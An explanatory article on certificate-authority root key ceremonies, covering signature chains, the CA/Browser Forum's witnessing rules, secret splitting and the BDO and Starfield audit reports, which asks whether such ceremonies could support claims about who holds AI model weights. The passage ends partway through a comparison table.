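# Auditor-witnessed root key generation, and whether it could anchor claims about who holds AI model weights

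## What is a root key, and why does it matter who holds it?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates, which are small files that tie a website's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of CAs whose certificates they accept. Each entry on that list depends on one secret number, called the root key. Anyone with a copy of it could impersonate websites to everybody whose software trusts the CA. CAs on these lists must therefore create their root keys in a scripted session, called a key ceremony, and have an outside auditor report on it.

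Companies that train large AI models also hold a secret that is easy to copy, the model's weights, which are a file of numbers learned in training. Governments have reasons to care who has that file, and a ceremony at the end of training might give them more reason to believe what a developer says about it. Whether a ceremony would do this depends on what such ceremonies achieve for root keys, which is easiest to explain starting with an ordinary web connection.

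### One connection, from the site to the root

Suppose someone opens a website whose certificate comes from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority (CA). The browser needs to check whether the machine that answers belongs to the site in the address bar or to someone in between. It does this using key pairs, each made up of two matching numbers, a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder can use the private key to compute a signature on a file. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key, but nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid one without the private key.

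Several of Let's Encrypt's keys use RSA. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash $h$, a short value that in practice identifies the file's exact contents. The public key is a pair of numbers $(n, e)$ and the private key is a number $d$. The signature is $s = h^d \bmod n$, the remainder when $h^d$ is divided by $n$. The checker computes $s^e \bmod n$, which equals $h$ if the signature is genuine, and compares the result with her own hash of the file. With toy values $n = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, a hash of 4 gives the signature 16, because $4^7 = 16{,}384$ leaves 16, and $16^3 = 4{,}096$ leaves 4 again. Real signers also pad the hash and use an $n$ so large that nobody can work out $d$ from the public key. ISRG Root X1, the root key that matters in this example, has 4,096 bits. Its private part is a number of roughly 1,200 digits, which would fit on a sheet of paper.

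The industry's rulebook, *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) by the CA/Browser Forum, defines a certificate as an electronic document that uses a signature to bind a public key to an identity. A website's server sends its certificate to the browser. Because certificates are public and anyone could resend one, the server also signs fresh data from the current connection with its private key. This signature lets the browser confirm that the server holds the private key matching the certificate, but the browser still has to check who signed the certificate.

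Let's Encrypt does not use a root key for that. It keeps its root keys offline and signs websites' certificates with the keys of intermediates, CAs one or more steps further down. One of the chains it offers by default looks like this:

site certificate ← YR1 ← Root YR ← ISRG Root X1

The browser checks the chain from left to right. It checks the signature on the site's certificate with the public key of YR1, an intermediate. It then checks YR1's certificate with Root YR's public key, and Root YR's certificate with ISRG Root X1's public key. Let's Encrypt generated Root YR in September 2025 to serve as a root in its own right, but by August 2026 browser makers had not yet added it to their lists of trusted roots, so for now it relies on a certificate signed by the older ISRG Root X1.

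The checking stops at ISRG Root X1. A root certificate is signed only by its own key, which shows only that whoever made the file had the key. The browser accepts it because the browser's maker put it on a list. Google calls this list a root store, and calls the body that decides what goes into it a root program. *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) says the roots in the store come from CAs that "have demonstrated why continued trust in them is justified", and Google reserves the right to remove a root whose owner breaks the rules. The series of signature checks therefore ends in one organisation's judgement of another. The browser itself can check very little about the organisation that Google judged. Let's Encrypt describes a CA as "a key and a name", and the software treats anyone who can use the key under that name as the CA.

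### What a copy would allow

Anyone with a copy of ISRG Root X1's private key could sign a certificate for any website, or set up an intermediate and sign from there. The signatures would pass every check in the chain because they would be made with the same key as the genuine ones. The thief would also need to get between a victim and the real site, which the PKI Consortium (2015), an industry group, said is especially easy on public Wi-Fi.

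The consortium was writing about a real case, though one on a smaller scale. From September 2014, Lenovo sold some consumer PCs with an advertising program called Superfish preinstalled. To read encrypted web traffic, the program added its own root certificate to the PC's list, using the same root on every machine. *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that an attacker could easily recover the private key from the software and then make a certificate for any website that all the affected machines would trust without a browser warning. Rob Graham, who ran a security firm, soon cracked the password that protected the key. The Superfish root was also valid for signing software, which raised concerns about malware, although the PKI Consortium knew of no reported case at the time.

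Superfish's root was never in a browser maker's root store, so the damage stopped at those PCs. Someone who stole a copy of a publicly trusted CA's root key could impersonate sites to every device that has the root. To limit such damage, Chrome and several other browsers also require proof that a new certificate appears in public logs, where the owner of the impersonated site might notice it, and a root programme that learns of the theft can remove the root. But both remedies depend on the thief using the key in a way that somebody sees.

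A root key is a number, so copying it leaves the original in place and gives nobody anything to see. The CA could open its safe the next morning, find the device that holds the key where it should be, and sign with it as before. Under the CA/Browser Forum's definition, a private key is compromised once an unauthorised person has learned its value or had access to it, whether or not that person ever uses it.

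A key's holder may not know for some time that it has been stolen, as a theft at Microsoft shows. The stolen key was not a CA's root key but one that signed login tokens, which show a mail server that a user has already proved who they are. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, hackers linked to the Chinese state forged tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. In May and June 2023 they used them to get into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The US State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, using a log that Microsoft sold only as part of a premium service. Ten days after the department contacted it, Microsoft found that the forged tokens had been signed with its own key.

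Microsoft's staff then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had got out, including that an insider had stolen it while it was being created. When the panel reported in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key had been stolen. An outside witness to the key's creation could have helped the investigators with the insider hypothesis, but could not have told them anything about the seven years that followed.

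### Keeping a key in few hands

Custody here means who holds a secret, how many copies exist, and who can use or copy it. Who can use or copy a secret matters as much as who holds it, because an employee who can make a machine sign whatever she likes doesn't need a copy of the key.

To control copies of a key, CAs rely on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses keys. A CA can set an HSM so that a key never leaves it unencrypted. The CA sends the HSM a file to sign, and the HSM returns the signature. Encrypted backups may still leave the device, because otherwise a CA would lose its root key if its only HSM were destroyed. Even a well-run CA therefore usually keeps several copies of its root key in known places.

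Multi-person control means that no single person can use the key. For example, the HSM might require three of seven smart cards before it will operate. Split knowledge means that no single person knows enough to rebuild a secret. Cutting a key in half is a poor way to achieve this, because each half reveals much of the key. Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. (Real systems use modular arithmetic, in which a single point reveals no information at all about the secret.) Using a parabola instead of a line raises the number of people needed to three, and higher-degree curves raise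 it further. The secret split this way can be the root key itself, the key that encrypts a backup, or whatever unlocks the HSM.

These measures limit what outsiders and single insiders can do to the CA. They do much less to reassure people outside the CA, who have only the CA's word for how it set up the device and who holds the cards.

### Who makes CAs do it

The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Bylaws* describe it as a voluntary gathering with no corporate status and no regulatory power over its members. Its voting members are certificate issuers, which are the CAs, and certificate consumers, which make browsers and other software that relies on certificates. The Forum's *Members* page lists thirteen consumers, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. To pass, a ballot needs two thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by consumers, so neither group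 can pass rules without support from the other. Bodies behind the audit schemes, such as WebTrust and the European standards institute ETSI, take part as non-voting associates.

By their own terms, the Forum's Baseline Requirements bind CAs only once software makers adopt and enforce them. Google does so for Chrome. A CA that wants its certificates to work in Chrome must follow the latest version of the Requirements and meet further conditions in Google's own policy. Under that policy, Chrome will drop any root whose key is more than 15 years old, apart from older roots on a transitional timetable and some case-by-case extensions. Let's Encrypt generated ISRG Root X1 on 4 June 2015 and expects browsers to trust it until about 4 June 2030.

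A CA faces direct commercial pressure. If it is not in the root stores, its certificates trigger warnings, and few websites would want them. It accepts scripts, cameras and auditors because the root programmes can refuse to admit it or can remove it later. No one currently has comparable power over an AI developer, and this will matter when we ask who could make a developer accept a witness.

### Weights, and the problem they share with keys

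A current AI model is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little until the model does its task well. The resulting numbers are called weights, and together with the model's code they are enough to run it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. Developers save checkpoints throughout a run, partly so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails.

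Someone who obtains the weights of a leading model gets the product of a very expensive training run without paying for it, which mainly worries the developer. They can also run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and train it further to remove its refusals, which is more a concern for governments. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines "frontier" models as those that match or exceed the most capable ones available when they are built, and that pose elevated risks if stolen or misused. As an example of the risk, it cites Anthropic's 2025 statement that the company could not rule out that its latest Claude model could help somebody develop biological weapons.

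Mitch and colleagues grant that developers already have reason to guard their intellectual property and reputations. They doubt that this is enough against a capable state, because firms in a race may come to see security as slowing them down, and because the security commitments that several have published are not legally binding. Three of the four arrangements they sketch as possible ways forward involve audits. An auditor checking where the weights are will need better evidence than the developer's assurance.

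A CA or an AI developer can easily prove that it has a secret. An outsider can send the CA a random number and ask for a signature on it, and the developer can run its model in front of a visitor. No similar test shows that nobody else could have done the same, and it is hard to say what evidence would, since outsiders cannot see what other copies exist. Destroying a copy in public doesn't help much, because it proves only that there is one copy fewer than before.

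Evidence about who holds a secret has to come from its history: where it was created, which machines it passed through, and who had access to them. Inspecting the secret can't show whether someone has copied it, because copying doesn't change it. No copies of a root key exist before the HSM generates it, so a person who watches from that point on can, in principle, account for every copy that anyone makes in the room.

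## What must a certificate authority do when it creates a root key?

The CA/Browser Forum's rule on creating root keys, section 6.1.1.1 of the Baseline Requirements, centers on having an auditor witness the process. The section is less than a page long and holds the CA mostly to standards set in the CA's own documents.

In the Forum's requirements, SHALL and MUST mark a duty, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that a CA may depart from after weighing the consequences. Members vote on changes to these words. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC104* (2026), for example, changed a MUST to a SHOULD for one field in websites' certificates, with the support of all 21 issuers and all five software makers that voted. The wording of section 6.1.1.1 discussed here comes from version 2.2.9, from August 2026.

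### Script, witness and report

When a certificate authority (CA) creates a key pair for a root certificate, it must write a Key Generation Script and follow it. It must have a Qualified Auditor witness the process or record a video of the entire process. It must then have a Qualified Auditor issue a report that gives an opinion on whether the CA followed its ceremony and on the controls used to keep the key intact and secret.

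The video can replace the auditor's presence but not the auditor's report. A CA that prefers to film still needs an auditor who is willing to sign an opinion on what happened. The auditor then works from the recording, and sees only what the camera saw. (Roots for one class of certificate are an exception, and the auditor has to attend.)

The CA/Browser Forum leaves many details open. It defines the script only as "a documented plan of procedures" for generating the key pair, so a two-page script could qualify. Section 6.1.1.1 doesn't specify who operates the camera or whether the auditor must watch the whole recording. It also sets no deadline for the witness report and doesn't require the CA to publish it. By contrast, a CA must publish its regular audit report within three months of the end of the period it covers, or provide a letter from the auditor explaining the delay.

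Even the sentence about the auditor's opinion is unclear. It requires the auditor to opine "that the CA followed its key ceremony" and then adds "the controls used" to protect the key, with no second verb. This could mean that the auditor confirms only that the CA applied the controls it had planned, or that the auditor also judges whether those controls were adequate. The difference is large because a CA can follow an inadequate plan exactly.

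The same three duties apply to a subordinate CA (the Forum's term for an intermediate) when its operator is neither the root's operator nor an affiliate of it. A subordinate CA without technical restrictions can sign certificates for any website, so a careless outside operator could do as much harm as a careless root operator, at least until somebody revokes its certificate. Affiliates are companies under common control. Where control depends on voting shares, local law sets the share required, but the Forum's minimum is 10 per cent. A company could therefore be an affiliate, and escape the stricter rule, while being far from wholly owned.

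For a subordinate run by the root's operator or an affiliate, the Forum only recommends a script and a witness or video, and doesn't mention a report. YR1, the intermediate that signed the website's certificate in the Let's Encrypt example, is one such subordinate.

| | Root keys, and keys for outside subordinates | Keys for the CA's own or affiliated subordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a script | Required | Recommended |
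| Auditor present, or full video | Required | Recommended |
| Auditor's report | Required | Not mentioned |
| Secure site, several people, suitable hardware, log, effective controls | Required | Required |

The Forum defines a root CA as one whose certificate is distributed by software makers, so no new key meets that definition on the day of its ceremony. A CA that hopes to get its new root into browsers must still meet every requirement in the stricter column, because nobody can witness the key's creation afterward.

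### What applies to every CA key

The last row of the table covers five duties that apply "in all cases". The CA must generate the key pair in a physically secured environment. The people who generate it must hold Trusted Roles, meaning the CA has appointed them to security-sensitive jobs, and they must work under multi-person control and split knowledge. They must generate the key inside a cryptographic module, which in practice means an HSM. The CA must log what it does. It must also maintain effective controls that give "reasonable assurance" that it generated and protected the key as planned. Reasonable assurance is an auditor's term for high confidence, short of certainty.

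The CA/Browser Forum requires the environment to be as secure as the CA has described in its Certificate Policy or its Certification Practice Statement, the documents in which a CA sets out how it works. The module must meet the requirements that the CA has disclosed there, and the controls must match those documents and the script. Much of the auditor's job is therefore to compare what the CA did with what it wrote. This helps outsiders, since a written promise is easier to check than an unwritten one, but it also means that two ceremonies with clean reports can differ a great deal in how well they protected the key.

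A CA must log each time it generates, backs up, stores, recovers, archives or destroys a key, along with events in the life of its cryptographic devices. Each entry needs a date and time, a description and, where applicable, the identity of the person who made the entry. The CA must show these records to its auditor and keep them for at least two years after the destruction of the key or the expiry or revocation of the last CA certificate for that key, whichever comes later. The record of a root key's creation should therefore outlast the key, even if the key is in use for 15 years.

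The minimum retention period is shorter for records of who entered and left the building. The Forum classes these as security events, and a CA may discard them two years after the event. The ceremony's log may well name the people in the room, but the door records that could confirm it may be gone after two years. A CA that had to investigate an old key, as Microsoft did, might then have little to check the log against. The Forum reminds CAs that they may keep records longer to help investigate incidents.

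### Backups and hardware

Once the key exists, section 5.2.2 governs its copies. Only people in Trusted Roles may back up, store or recover a CA's private key, and they must do so in a physically secured environment under at least dual control, meaning at least two people must take part. This rule, the document's main limit on copying, restricts who can make backups and how, but there is no limit on how many a CA may have.

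Section 6.2.7 sets the fixed hardware standard that section 6.1.1.1 lacks. A CA must protect its private key in a device certified in one of two ways. The first is level 3 of FIPS 140-2 or its successor FIPS 140-3, the US government's standards for cryptographic modules. At level 3 of four, a device has to resist physical tampering, for instance by erasing its keys when somebody opens the case. The second is an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, at assurance level 4 or higher out of seven. Because a laboratory has already tested the device model, an auditor at a ceremony doesn't need to take the device apart, but does need some reason to believe that it is the certified model.

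For a key outside such a device, as in a backup, section 6.2 allows "physical security, encryption, or a combination of both", as long as the method prevents disclosure. The next sentence requires the CA to encrypt its private key with a method strong enough to resist attack for as long as the key, or part of a key, remains in use. These sentences are hard to reconcile, because the first alone would let a CA keep an unencrypted root key in a good safe, so a cautious CA will encrypt every backup. The mention of key parts allows for secret splitting of the kind Shamir invented.

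### The blank sections

In this part of the document, section 6.2.2, "Private key (n out of m) multi-person control", has a heading but no text. The same is true of section 6.2.10, on destroying private keys, and of the sections on escrow (leaving a key with a third party) and on activating and deactivating keys. Section 6.2.6, on moving keys into and out of a module, covers only the case in which one CA generates a key for a subordinate CA and has to send it over. It doesn't cover a CA moving its own root key from an old HSM to a new one.

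According to the introduction to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a blank section means that the Forum has not yet decided anything on that topic. Where the members have decided to set no rule, they write "No stipulation", as in section 4.12.1 on key escrow and recovery policy. The document follows the outline of RFC 3647, a standard table of contents for such policies, so that readers can compare one policy with another. The Forum adopted this outline in April 2015, and more than eleven years later it has neither set a rule for destroying a root key nor decided to have none.

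The blank under 6.2.2 matters because the Forum requires multi-person control when a CA creates a key and dual control when it handles backups, but doesn't set how many people must act together or how many people can be eligible to do so. Suppose that any two of $m$ card holders can unlock an HSM. Then $m(m-1)/2$ pairs could misuse the key together, which is 1 pair for two card holders and 190 for twenty. Both arrangements count as dual control. If unlocking the HSM instead takes any three of seven card holders, there are 35 possible groups, and a dishonest employee has to recruit two colleagues instead of one. An outsider who knows only that a CA meets the Baseline Requirements can't tell which of these arrangements it uses.

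The Forum prescribes no method for destroying a key, but a CA must log the destruction. Audit schemes also have criteria for moving and destroying keys. Still, the Baseline Requirements provide no way to tell how many copies of a root key remain.

Members found another gap in October 2026, after some intermediate certificates turned out to have weak ECDSA keys. In ECDSA, the private key is a number $d$, and the public key is the point you get by adding together $d$ copies of a fixed point on a curve. If $d$ is small, anyone can find it by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. The usual validity check on the public key doesn't catch this, because a small $d$ still gives a valid point on the curve. For RSA keys, there is at least a recommendation that the modulus $n$ have no factor below 752.

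The CA/Browser Forum's published minutes also record a structural problem. Aaron Gable of ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, noted that section 6.1.1.3 requires CAs to reject weak keys from websites, but no section covers a CA that generates a weak key of its own. He suggested applying the same checks to all CA and website keys before anyone signs a certificate for them, and the meeting's chair, Dimitris Zacharopoulos, agreed to work on a draft. In late November the Forum listed no pending ballot with a title about creating CA keys. Until such a rule exists, a CA could follow a careful script in front of an auditor and still produce a key that an attacker could guess. The attacker would not need to steal a copy, so an accurate record of every copy would not help.

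### Who counts as a Qualified Auditor

Under section 8.2, a Qualified Auditor can be a person, a firm or a group that collectively meets the following conditions. The auditor must be independent of the CA and able to audit against one of the schemes the CA/Browser Forum accepts. They must employ people proficient in public-key systems, information security, auditing and attestation, the accountant's term for reporting on somebody else's claims. They must be subject to a law, a government regulation or a professional code of ethics. They must also carry at least one million US dollars of professional liability insurance, unless they are a government's internal auditing agency.

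The remaining conditions depend on the scheme. An auditor who uses WebTrust needs a licence from WebTrust. One who uses the European standards needs accreditation under ISO 17065, an international standard for certification bodies, and ETSI's additional requirements. These conditions matter more than the general ones because they let an outside body revoke an auditor's status.

The Forum requires auditors to be independent but doesn't define independence, and Section 8.3, on the auditor's relationship to the CA, is blank. The Forum in effect relies on the professional codes that bind auditors, which have detailed rules on conflicts of interest. It also makes an exception for government-run CAs. If a government CA's own policy requires a different internal audit scheme, the CA may use that scheme, provided that it covers everything in one of the accepted schemes or has comparable criteria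 that the public can read. The auditor and the CA may then both belong to the same state.

### How the audit schemes test the rule

An auditor needs more concrete criteria than section 6.1.1.1 gives, and the two main audit schemes provide them. WebTrust came from the accountancy profession, and according to the CA/Browser Forum, a task force of the American and Canadian accountants' institutes helped develop the Baseline Requirements. Criterion 4.1 of WebTrust's *Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* covers key generation. It repeats most of the duties that apply to every CA key, often in the same words. It also lists what a key generation script should contain, which the Forum did not do.

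Under that list, a script sets out each participant's role, who approved the ceremony, and the hardware and activation materials, such as smart cards, that it needs. It also describes the individual steps, the physical security of the room, and how the hardware and cards will be stored afterwards. Participants and witnesses sign to confirm whether the ceremony followed the script, which has a place to note any deviations. An auditor can check such a list item by item. The note of deviations may be the most useful item, because a long ceremony rarely goes exactly to plan and a record with no deviations may be less believable than one with a few.

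The European counterpart, ETSI's EN 319 411-1, requires a documented procedure that covers who takes part, what each role does in each phase, their responsibilities during and after the ceremony, and what evidence they must collect. The CA itself then writes a report on the ceremony. For a root key, the officer responsible for the ceremony signs the report, and so does a trustworthy person from outside the CA's management, such as a notary or auditor.

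Under the Baseline Requirements, a European CA that wants browsers to trust its root needs a Qualified Auditor's report, even if a notary has signed the CA's own report. The CA/Browser Forum wants the opinion of someone who understands the equipment. A notary can confirm who was in the room and what they signed, but probably can't tell whether someone has configured an HSM to export keys unencrypted.

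### Where the rule came from

The requirement for an auditor at the ceremony seems to have come from the Forum's earlier guidelines for Extended Validation (EV) certificates, which date from 2007. Before issuing an EV certificate, a CA checks the legal identity of the organisation behind a website as well as its control of the domain name. The EV guidelines require a Qualified Auditor to attend the creation of the root key, and don't accept a video instead. They also define the auditor's opinion more clearly than the Baseline Requirements do. The auditor must state that the CA documented its procedures for generating and protecting the key, included appropriate detail in its script, maintained effective controls, and carried out every procedure in the script. The auditor therefore has to judge the script itself, whereas under the Baseline Requirements the auditor only has to say whether the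 CA followed it.

The CA/Browser Forum adopted version 1.0 of the Baseline Requirements on 22 November 2011, and it took effect on 1 July 2012. It applied the script, the witness and the report to publicly trusted website certificates in general, and allowed a video as an alternative to attendance. The document's revision history lists new auditor qualifications in a ballot of May 2012 and a further change for ETSI auditors in October 2014. The reorganisation of April 2015 gave the rule its present number. No later ballot in that history, up to version 2.2.8 in 2026, has a title about how CAs create their keys.

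Unless a provision states otherwise, the Requirements apply only to events on or after 1 July 2012. A CA that created its root key before that date did not have to hold a witnessed ceremony under the Requirements, and it can't have that key's creation witnessed now. Chrome will gradually remove these older roots from its store under its 15-year limit on root keys.

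## What happens at a key ceremony, and what does the auditor's report say?

The Baseline Requirements leave most of the detail to each CA's own documents, so this section follows one ceremony as an example. On 3 September 2025, in Utah, Let's Encrypt created the keys for two new roots. Root YR, which appeared in the chain for the example website, has an RSA key, and Root YE has an ECDSA key. Let's Encrypt had posted its plan for public comment in July, and it later published the auditor's clean report. In May 2026, Let's Encrypt found a mistake in certificates from the day of the ceremony, so the case also tests how much a clean report covers.

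### The plan and the public comments

Gable (2025) posted the plan, *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*, to a Mozilla mailing list on 18 July, almost seven weeks before the ceremony. Let's Encrypt would create the two roots and six intermediates, three under each root, and sign three cross-certificates.

A cross-certificate is an additional certificate for a CA that already has one. The new roots would need cross-certificates until browser makers added the roots to their lists. ISRG Root X1 would sign one for Root YR, and ISRG Root X2, its ECDSA counterpart, would sign one for Root YE. Root X1 would also renew an older cross-certificate for Root X2. In total, the plan called for eight new key pairs and eleven certificates.

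A certificate is a statement about a key, so if it contains a mistake, the CA can revoke it and sign a corrected one for the same key. But if somebody has copied the key itself, the CA has to start again with a new one.

Gable also explained some of the choices. Creating both roots together would keep the RSA and ECDSA sides of the system the same age. The cross-certificates would last seven years instead of the previous five, so that they would not be close to expiring at the next root ceremony, presumably in 2030. The new intermediates would be usable only for identifying websites, because some root programmes had begun to require this of new applicants. A certificate lists its permitted uses in a field called Extended Key Usage (EKU), where "serverAuth" means identifying websites. Gable mentioned this limit for the intermediates but not for the cross-certificates.

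He linked to preview versions of all the certificates and asked for comments on any problems, large or small. On the mailing list, Sándor Szőke of Microsec, a Hungarian CA, asked whether the Baseline Requirements required the roots to include a field missing from the previews. Gable answered that the Requirements only recommend that field, and that in a self-signed root it would repeat information from another field.

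The plan drew more comments on Let's Encrypt's own forum, under *Preview of our upcoming Root Ceremony* (2025). Several people worried about the names, since "Ye" is also the legal name of the musician formerly known as Kanye West. Others asked why the chains had to get longer and why Let's Encrypt was staying with a slower elliptic curve. One person suspected that a name like YE1 broke a rule in the Baseline Requirements against internal names, and Gable pointed to another section that allows it.

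### The demonstration files

The previews came from a public repository that Let's Encrypt uses to develop and rehearse its ceremonies. Let's Encrypt describes the configuration files there as nearly identical to those it used in the real ceremonies. For each ceremony, the repository has a description, the configuration files, and a short program that specifies which version of the ceremony software to run. Anyone can run a rehearsal with SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM on an ordinary computer.

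A ceremony that creates new keys may also use old ones. In the 2025 ceremony, Let's Encrypt had to sign the cross-certificates with the private keys of ISRG Root X1 and Root X2, which it normally keeps offline. A rehearsal also needs keys for the older roots, but Let's Encrypt keeps no private keys in the repository, not even the worthless ones from earlier rehearsals. Anyone rehearsing the 2025 ceremony therefore has to rerun every earlier ceremony first to generate them.

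The real script is a different document from the demonstration. Gable explained on the forum that the demonstration has to run on all sorts of developers' machines, while the real script runs only on a dedicated computer and refers to the actual HSMs. Let's Encrypt mechanically transforms the demonstration files into the real scripts and settings. Its policy management authority and security officers then review and approve the result. The CA locks the script before the day of the ceremony, so the auditor has a fixed text to compare with what people do.

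An outsider can learn a lot from the demonstration about what the ceremony will produce, but much less about how staff will guard the keys, because SoftHSM has no safe, smart cards or backup device.

### In the room

The repository doesn't contain the locked script, so some of the steps have to come from another CA's ceremony. A week earlier, on 27 and 28 August 2025, Starfield Technologies, a subsidiary of GoDaddy, created three roots in Phoenix, Arizona. Starfield Technologies' *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report* gives the titles of the procedures that its staff followed, though not their text. Arranged in a likely working order, the titles suggest this sequence:

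1. Staff initialise the HSM and set up a partition, a section of the device reserved for one set of keys.
2. They connect the HSM to the computer that will send it commands.
3. They generate the root keys and make the root certificates.
4. They generate keys for the intermediates and sign the intermediates' certificates.
5. They have the roots sign revocation lists, the files in which a CA names certificates that it has withdrawn.
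6. They copy the partition to a backup HSM.
7. They transfer files by USB drive, presumably because the machines have no network connection.

The third step gives the ceremony its name and doesn't take long. The ceremony software requests a key pair of a given type, such as 4,096-bit RSA, from the HSM. The HSM draws random numbers, computes the private key from them, keeps it, and returns the public key. The software then fills in a certificate with the root's name, public key, dates and permitted uses. It sends the hash of this certificate to the HSM, which returns a signature. The HSM signs a root certificate with the new key and a cross-certificate with the older root's key.

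Some people operate the computer, others hold the tokens or passwords that unlock the HSM, and the auditors watch. According to Gable, Let's Encrypt also records its ceremonies, although an auditor in the room would have been enough.

The number of copies of the key that exist after the ceremony depends on the backup step. Starfield's list includes a procedure for backing up a partition to a backup HSM, so its keys end up in at least two devices. Let's Encrypt's auditor examined the controls over backup copies but did not state publicly how many there were or where they went. The public gets the certificates and the auditor's report. The number and location of the backups belong in the CA's private records, along with the video, the log and the signed script with any deviations.

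### How three people can share a secret

Let's Encrypt's auditor also confirmed that staff worked under multi-person control and split knowledge. Shamir's method is one way to split knowledge. For example, it can divide a secret among three people so that any two of them can recover it.

Let the secret be 5. A machine picks a random slope, in this case 3, and uses the line $f(x) = 5 + 3x$ modulo 17. "Modulo 17" means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17, so every result lies between 0 and 16. It gives each person the value of the line at a different point:

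$$f(1) = 8, \quad f(2) = 11, \quad f(3) = 14$$

The secret is the value at zero. The first and second people subtract their shares to get the slope, $11 - 8 = 3$, then go back one step from 8 to get $8 - 3 = 5$. The second and third people also find a slope of 3, and go back two steps from 11 to get 5. The first and third people are two steps apart, so they halve the difference, $(14 - 8)/2 = 3$, and go back one step from 8 to get 5.

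From their share alone, the first person knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves 8 after division by 17. The secret could be 5 with a slope of 3, or 12 with a slope of 13, because $12 + 13 = 25$, which also leaves 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits with exactly one slope, and the machine chose the slope at random, so one share gives no hint of the secret. In ordinary arithmetic with positive slopes, a share of 8 would have shown that the secret was below 8.

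If one person loses a share or leaves the company, the other two can still recover the secret. But whoever combines two shares learns the secret, so it is safest to combine them inside an HSM.

An HSM can also enforce multi-person control without splitting anything, by holding the whole key and working only after enough people log in. Either way, a visitor would see much the same thing, with several people presenting cards before the device works. Let's Encrypt's auditor did not identify the HSMs in its report or explain how they divide secrets, so readers can't tell whether the devices use Shamir's method. The Starfield report is no clearer, although "SA7" and "LUNA" in its procedure titles probably refer to Thales's Luna line of HSMs. Neither report gives the number of people who must act together.

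### What the auditor signed

Let's Encrypt hired the accounting firm BDO. BDO USA's three-page *Report of the Independent Accountant*, dated 30 September 2025, comes with a statement by Let's Encrypt's management, called the assertion. Josh Aas, the executive director of ISRG, signed the assertion the same day.

In the assertion, management makes seven claims about the ceremony on 3 September. It claims that Let's Encrypt followed its own policies on creating and protecting keys, wrote a script with appropriate and detailed procedures, maintained effective controls, and carried out every procedure in the script. It also claims that Let's Encrypt created the keys in a secure place, using people in trusted roles under multi-person control and split knowledge, and inside suitable hardware. The benchmark for all seven claims is WebTrust's criterion 4.1.

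The claims include the quality of the script, as the older EV guidelines require, so BDO's opinion covers that as well as whether Let's Encrypt followed its plan.

To test the claims, BDO lists five procedures:

1. It gained an understanding of the documented plan for creating the keys.
2. It reviewed the script against standard industry practice.
3. It tested controls over the integrity, confidentiality and availability of all the private keys during the ceremony. This included backup copies and the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to them.
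4. It physically observed every procedure and compared it with the script.
5. It did whatever else it considered necessary.

The third procedure is the most relevant to custody, because even a well-generated key in a secure HSM is of little use if someone leaves with a copy. BDO doesn't give details of how it ran the tests or what it found, or specify which industry practices it used for the second procedure. Readers therefore have to trust that the firm was competent and checked the right things.

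Management claims that its controls gave "reasonable assurance" that staff created the keys as planned, and BDO states that it planned its own work to get "reasonable assurance" that management's claims were fair. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, so the reader has to allow for doubt at both steps. BDO followed standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which also require the auditor to consider the risk that management's claims are wrong because of fraud as well as honest error.

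BDO's opinion is a single sentence, which finds management's assertion "fairly stated, in all material respects". The opinion covers only what management chose to assert. "Material" means important enough to affect a reader's decisions, and the auditor judges what counts. An auditor can give a clean opinion despite small departures from the script. If someone dropped a smart card or repeated a command, the signed script might record it, but the public report would not.

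BDO then adds a disclaimer that it makes no statement about the quality of any Let's Encrypt service other than its key generation in Utah, or about whether the services suit any customer's purpose. BDO addressed the report to Let's Encrypt's management, although root programmes and the public need it most.

### Tying the report to particular keys

An attachment to BDO's opinion gives the SHA-256 hash of each root's certificate, so that the CA can't later substitute two different keys for the "two root keys" the opinion covers. SHA-256 is a widely used hashing method that produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The hash for Root YR begins with E57B7E6F. Anyone can download Root YR's certificate, compute its hash and compare all 64 characters.

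The hash identifies the certificate, and the certificate contains the public key that matches the private one, so BDO could identify the private key precisely without seeing it. But the hash can't show where the key came from. If someone had generated the key at home the week before and loaded it into the HSM, the certificate would look the same, so the evidence that the key was generated in that room comes from the people who watched.

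The attachment also lists a key identifier for each root, a shorter value that CAs usually compute from the public key alone. A different root signed the cross-certificate for Root YR, so its hash differs from that of the self-signed certificate. Its key identifier should be the same, because both certificates contain the same key. A reader can therefore connect the cross-certificate to the key that BDO's staff saw Let's Encrypt create. BDO does not list the cross-certificate, so its opinion does not cover that certificate's contents.

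The six intermediates are also missing from the attachment. Gable says in *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* that the September ceremony created them along with the roots. The Baseline Requirements only recommend a witness for a CA's own intermediates, so Let's Encrypt was free to leave them out of the report. The report lists two of the eleven certificates in the July plan.

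### Starfield's report beside it

Schellman, the firm that witnessed Starfield's ceremony, described its five procedures and stated its opinion in almost the same words as BDO. The two managements also describe the purpose of their ceremonies in the same phrases. Both reports evidently follow a common template, so a root programme can easily spot a missing claim, but readers can learn little from the wording about how good a particular ceremony was. The reports differ mainly in how they identify things.

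| | Let's Encrypt | Starfield |
|---|---|---|
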